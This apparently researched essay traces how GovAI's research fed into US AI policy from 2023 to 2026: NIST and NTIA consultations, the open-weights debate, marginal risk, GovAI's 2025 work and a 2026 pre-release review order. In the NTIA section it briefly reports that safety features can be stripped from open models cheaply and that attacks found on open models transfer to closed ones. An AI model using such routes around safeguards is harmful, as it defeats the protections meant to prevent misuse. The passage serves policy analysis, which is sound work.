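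In July 2024, NIST published its generative AI profile and a first draft of its misuse guidance, both voluntary. The misuse draft takes the same general approach as the submission, in which developers anticipate misuse, plan for it, manage the risk before deployment and are transparent about how they do so. It sets no numerical limit on the risk of an attack.

The resemblance is weak evidence of influence. The submission recommended that NIST draw on a British government paper that set out nine emerging safety practices, and took its examples of decision rules from Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST could have found the same ideas in those sources or in the other responses it received.

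### The case for caution with open weights

The researchers had raised open-weight models in their submission to OSTP, under the heading of democracy. Schuett and colleagues argued that "democratizing AI" means distributing its benefits fairly and giving people a say in important decisions about it, and does not require companies to publish their most capable models. Anyone with the right training, such as a computer science graduate student, could remove the safety restrictions from a published model, and the developer could not withdraw the model afterwards.

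Elizabeth Seger, one of the four authors, developed the argument with a larger group in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), which appeared a month before the order. Seger and colleagues accepted that open-sourcing had brought large net benefits for most software and AI. Outsiders can examine an open model for flaws, progress is faster, and control does not rest with a few companies. But they argued that the risks of some highly capable near-future models might outweigh those benefits, and that developers should not release the weights of such models, at least at first.

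They also looked for other ways to get the same benefits. A developer could release a model in stages, give selected researchers deeper access, or pay outsiders to find flaws. Sharing profits and involving the public in decisions could spread the gains and control more widely. But most of these alternatives let the developer decide who gets access, so they may exclude researchers the company dislikes, who could still download open weights.

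### How NTIA used the paper

Section 4.6 of the order directed the Commerce Department to consult the public on open weights and report to the president, but took no position on the issue. The department's NTIA cited Seger and colleagues in its request for comment in February 2024, received 332 comments and published its report in July.

NTIA cites the paper three times in its discussion of public safety:

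- Direct access to the weights lets people strip out safety features. NTIA cites two other works for the same point, including one whose authors removed the safeguards from a version of Llama 2 for under $200.
- Protections that work for a closed model, such as screening what users send to it, do not reliably work for an open one.
- People can use an open model to discover attacks on closed ones. A method for getting around Llama 2's safeguards, for instance, also worked on GPT-4 and Claude.

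The paper is the only source NTIA cites for the second and third points. These citations show that NTIA used GovAI research on how safeguards fail, but it did not adopt the paper's conclusion about which models to withhold.

NTIA's 286 endnotes contain a few other, smaller traces of GovAI's work. They cite *Frontier AI Regulation* once, on how foreign developers can learn from the design of open models, and they cite a paper, also published by GovAI, on researchers' access to models. One note quotes an industry group's comment that cites Seger and colleagues in support of openness. None of the notes cites a comment from GovAI or its researchers, which is consistent with GovAI's own list for 2024.

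Other commenters in the consultation supported the paper's alternatives to full release. RAND recommended controlled access as a way to keep many of the benefits, and Anthony Barrett wanted developers to release models in stages before publishing any weights.

### The marginal-risk objection

NTIA found too little evidence to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be, and recommended none for the time being. Its reasoning relied on *marginal risk*, the idea that officials should count only the danger open weights add to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other technology.

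More than a dozen commenters supported this approach, including Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which took the biological risks seriously. The approach is a strong objection to arguments that list everything a bad actor could do with an open model but leave out what that person could do without it. NTIA found that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than information already on the internet, although it mentioned a biology model in a note as a possible counterexample.

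The test can also support restriction. NTIA reported that open models had made it much easier to produce sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent, whereas providers of closed models can more easily block such requests. But the image models involved generally had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so a rule based on the order's definition would not have covered them.

Marginal risk is less helpful for models that do not exist yet. NTIA compared future open models with those whose weights were already public, so a series of releases could each add a small risk and together add a large one. It also admitted that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after a dangerous model was out, when nobody could recall it. Seger and colleagues worried about this situation. They and NTIA agreed on much of the uncertainty, but the researchers wanted developers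 to hold back the most capable models until more was known, while NTIA thought restrictions would prevent people from learning about the risks.

NTIA proposed watching closed models for early warnings, because open models tend to reach the same capabilities later. Commenters estimated the delay at between about six months and a year and a half, though Meta thought no general estimate was possible. For each risk, officials would choose indicators and decide in advance what level would make them consider acting. For example, if a model enabled someone with a master's degree to make a weapon from materials that specialist suppliers sell without legal restrictions, the government would consider restricting either the models or the materials.

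The plan depends on the government noticing these risks in time, but NTIA acknowledged that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of them and respond effectively.

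## What changed after January 2025?

The Trump administration revoked Executive Order 14110 and set out to promote American AI instead. GovAI did more work on US policy in 2025 than in 2024, but mainly on jobs, exports and data centres. Its researchers still wrote about audits, risk limits and regulators, mostly for companies, Britain and the EU.

### The federal measures

President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, according to Mondaq (2026). On 23 January 2025, he signed Executive Order 14179, which called for an AI Action Plan. OSTP asked the public how the plan could maintain American dominance in AI and spare companies "unnecessarily burdensome requirements". NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information* puts the number of responses at 10,068, about seven times as many as NTIA had received on AI accountability in 2023.

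BIS had not finalised its reporting rule when President Biden left office, and the revocation cancelled the instruction to write it. Another Biden measure, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have created an export-control category for model weights. BIS rescinded that rule in May, according to an essay in the Harvard Law Review.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI still tested models under voluntary agreements with developers, but it now focused on national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The department also told it to resist foreign rules that burdened American companies.

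The Action Plan followed on 23 July. It encouraged open-weight models and left developers to decide whether to release them. A year earlier, NTIA had also declined to recommend restricting these models, but it wanted officials to watch for signs that restrictions might become necessary. But the plan also gave CAISI the job of evaluating frontier models for national-security risks.

### What GovAI did in 2025

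GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024, and its research team grew from 11 to 17 people. It took on two visiting researchers to work on US policy and held its first Washington fellowship in October.

Much of the US work was economic. Sam Manning, who had co-signed the 2024 comment on the BIS reporting rule, advised the Department of Labor on how to measure AI's effects on workers, a task the Action Plan had assigned to the department. Manning also helped to estimate how much language models could affect work at American companies. On average, an estimated 17 per cent of a workforce's tasks were exposed to the models directly, rising to 47 per cent if companies partly built the models into their other software.

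Amelia Michael compared the cost of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in the United States and the United Arab Emirates and found that the totals were similar. Energy was cheaper in the United States, but construction cost more and permits took longer. Michael concluded that American companies were probably looking to the Emirates for other reasons, such as subsidies or business opportunities, though there was little public data.

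GovAI's list of 2025 outputs includes no reply to the Action Plan request or to the later consultations on the federal AI research plan, on regulations that hinder AI, and on exports of American AI. The 2024 list included four comments to federal agencies under the heading "policy advice". GovAI dropped that heading from the 2025 report, so it may have stopped listing such comments rather than stopped submitting them. Just Security's round-up of Action Plan responses does not name GovAI, but it covers only about a dozen organisations, so the omission is not evidence that GovAI did not respond.

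The table compares the 2025 work with examples from the two previous years.

| Subject | 2023 and 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Mandatory audits, proposed to NTIA | Independent reviews of whether companies follow their own safety frameworks |
| Biological risk | A limit on the risk a model may add, suggested to NIST | An estimate of how much risk a given capability would add |
| Training compute | Reports above a threshold, proposed to OSTP | A forecast of how many models will exceed various thresholds by 2028 |
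| Exports | A comment to BIS on chip controls | An article on export controls and export promotion |
| Work | Estimates of which jobs language models could affect | Similar estimates for companies, and advice for the Department of Labor |
| Regulators | Possible federal licensing | A regulator for Britain; supervision of frontier developers |

The researchers' subjects changed less than their audience and the policy tools they worked on. In 2023 they asked federal agencies to place duties on developers. In 2025 their safety work mostly helped companies write and follow their own frameworks, which set out the risks a company will not accept and how it will avoid them. They also proposed STREAM, a standard for how developers should report tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities.

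This move towards voluntary measures began before the change of president. Three of the four federal comments from 2024 were about NIST's voluntary guidance.

The researchers also continued to see a role for binding rules. Peter Wills described regulatory supervision of frontier developers as a potentially good way to manage risk without blocking innovation. Oliver Ritchie, Markus Anderljung and Tom Rachman proposed a flexible regulator for advanced AI in Britain. As a vice-chair, Anderljung also helped draft the EU's code of practice, which explains how developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can meet their legal obligations. For 2026, GovAI planned research on how companies could comply with new laws in California, New York and the EU.

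Some 2025 papers filled gaps in the earlier proposals. Iyngkarran Kumar and Manning's forecast is relevant to the concern that a fixed compute threshold will eventually cover too many developers to police. Luca Righetti worked on estimating biological risk. Schuett and colleagues had only rough methods for this when they suggested their 0.1 per cent limit in February 2024.

Righetti combined historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events. He considered AI systems that let an extra 10 per cent of people with science degrees make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent, adding an average of 12,000 deaths a year. That works out to about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

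If the 2024 limit meant 0.1 percentage points a year, an increase of 0.85 points would be more than eight times the limit. The comparison is rough, because the limit covered any biological attack and Righetti counted only epidemics. Six subject experts and five top forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar median estimates, but with wide uncertainty. Estimates like this can show which assumptions matter most, but they are still too uncertain to determine whether a model falls just above or below a limit.

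### Why the work changed

The new administration's priorities can explain only part of the change in GovAI's audience, because GovAI had already spent less time with US policymakers in 2024, while Biden was still president. That year its staff helped the EU carry out its AI Act, and some worked temporarily inside the British government. European demand can therefore explain much of the change, but not why US work then grew in 2025, as GovAI had planned at the start of that year.

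The revocation of Executive Order 14110 may also have reduced the number of comments from GovAI's researchers without changing anyone's views. The order had directed agencies to write a series of documents, and the researchers commented on several of them. After it was revoked, there were fewer such drafts to comment on, although anyone could have responded to the Action Plan request.

Staff departures account for little of the change. Lennart Heim, who had worked on compute and export controls, had left for RAND by early 2024, but he still co-wrote two of the papers on GovAI's 2025 list. Anderljung and Manning stayed, as did Jonas Schuett, who now publishes as Jonas Freund and leads the risk management team. New arrivals probably mattered more. Righetti joined in early 2025 and started the team that studies how people could use AI to cause harm.

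AI had also changed. Developers were getting better results by letting models use more compute while answering, which a threshold based on training compute does not count. Toby Ord examined what this meant for regulation. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making phone calls or buying goods, raised the question of who is responsible for what they do. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed shared systems for linking an agent to its user and for detecting and remedying harm. These changes in AI do not explain the work on exports and data centres, which is closer to the Action Plan's subjects.

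Other organisations were emphasising similar topics. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) came from a research nonprofit with interests close to GovAI's. Its executive summary has three aims: to make American AI trustworthy, to deny adversaries advanced computing, and to prepare for new capabilities. The recommendations include:

- security standards strong enough to protect model weights from well-resourced attackers;
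- tighter controls on chip exports, including Nvidia's H20;
- a federal contact point for voluntary testing of dual-use foundation models;
- a centre for evaluating AI, which could be a restructured AI Safety Institute or a replacement for it.

The institute also suggested a pilot registry of advanced chips inside BIS. GovAI's researchers had proposed a chip registry to OSTP in July 2023 as part of their case for governing frontier models through compute, whereas the institute mainly wanted to stop smuggling to China. Advocates could therefore justify some of the 2023 ideas to the new administration on grounds of security and competition. The institute's example does not explain why GovAI listed no response of its own.

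### The move to Washington

GovAI expanded its American operation further in 2026. By July, it had six researchers working on US policy and hoped eventually to have dozens of staff there, according to its job notice *Head of US Policy*. The notice dates the Washington office to 2025, but the annual report says GovAI was still setting one up in 2026. That summer, GovAI was recruiting someone to help find an office, according to its job notice *DC Chief of Staff*.

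GovAI also offered a free 12-week course for federal and think-tank staff from September. GovAI's *U.S. AI Policy Program* describes the course as bipartisan. According to the July notice, GovAI wants researchers who help people make informed decisions and do not argue for "predetermined conclusions". The notice also says that GovAI produces some analysis privately, at the request of the people who use it. As that private work grows, GovAI's publications will be a less complete record of what its researchers tell the government.

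### The 2026 framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The order concerns the security risks of advanced AI, especially cyberattacks. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the president still rejects "overly burdensome regulation".

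The order nevertheless set up a way for the government to examine models before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026).

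As written, this resembles the voluntary pilot that Schuett and colleagues had suggested to OSTP in July 2023. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. According to Just Security, it also invokes no statute that would allow mandatory approval, and courts would probably block an attempt to impose it.

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, showing that the government could stop a release by other means. Later that month, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Anthropic's models returned on 1 July. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June.

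The description is partly right. A company that knows the government can withdraw its product has good reason to seek approval first, whatever the order calls the process. But a licensing law would require every covered developer to get permission, whereas officials intervened only against particular models. Such intervention is closer to the power to halt a release that GovAI's researchers proposed in their June 2023 submission to NTIA.

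In January 2024, Anderljung and Korinek warned that existing law left officials' powers over a dangerous release unclear. The dispute over export controls supports their warning. Under those controls, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this rule fits AI models poorly, because a foreign user has only potential access to answers the model has not yet produced, and BIS has said that potential access does not count as an export. The AI Diffusion Rule might have offered a firmer basis, but the administration had rescinded it.

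The safeguards also differ. The 2023 white paper called for people outside government and industry to help write the safety standards and check the models. The administration finished its framework in early August 2026 but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) reports that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for information about the framework.

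The James Madison Institute warns that officials who control a company's access to the market can demand concessions, including over what its models are allowed to output. This objection applies to any approval system, and secrecy makes it more serious. Public criteria would not prevent such bargaining, but a company could at least cite them when officials asked for something else.

None of the six recent pieces featured on GovAI's website is about the June order. One is about embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside an AI company and examine internal systems and practices they could not judge from the model alone.
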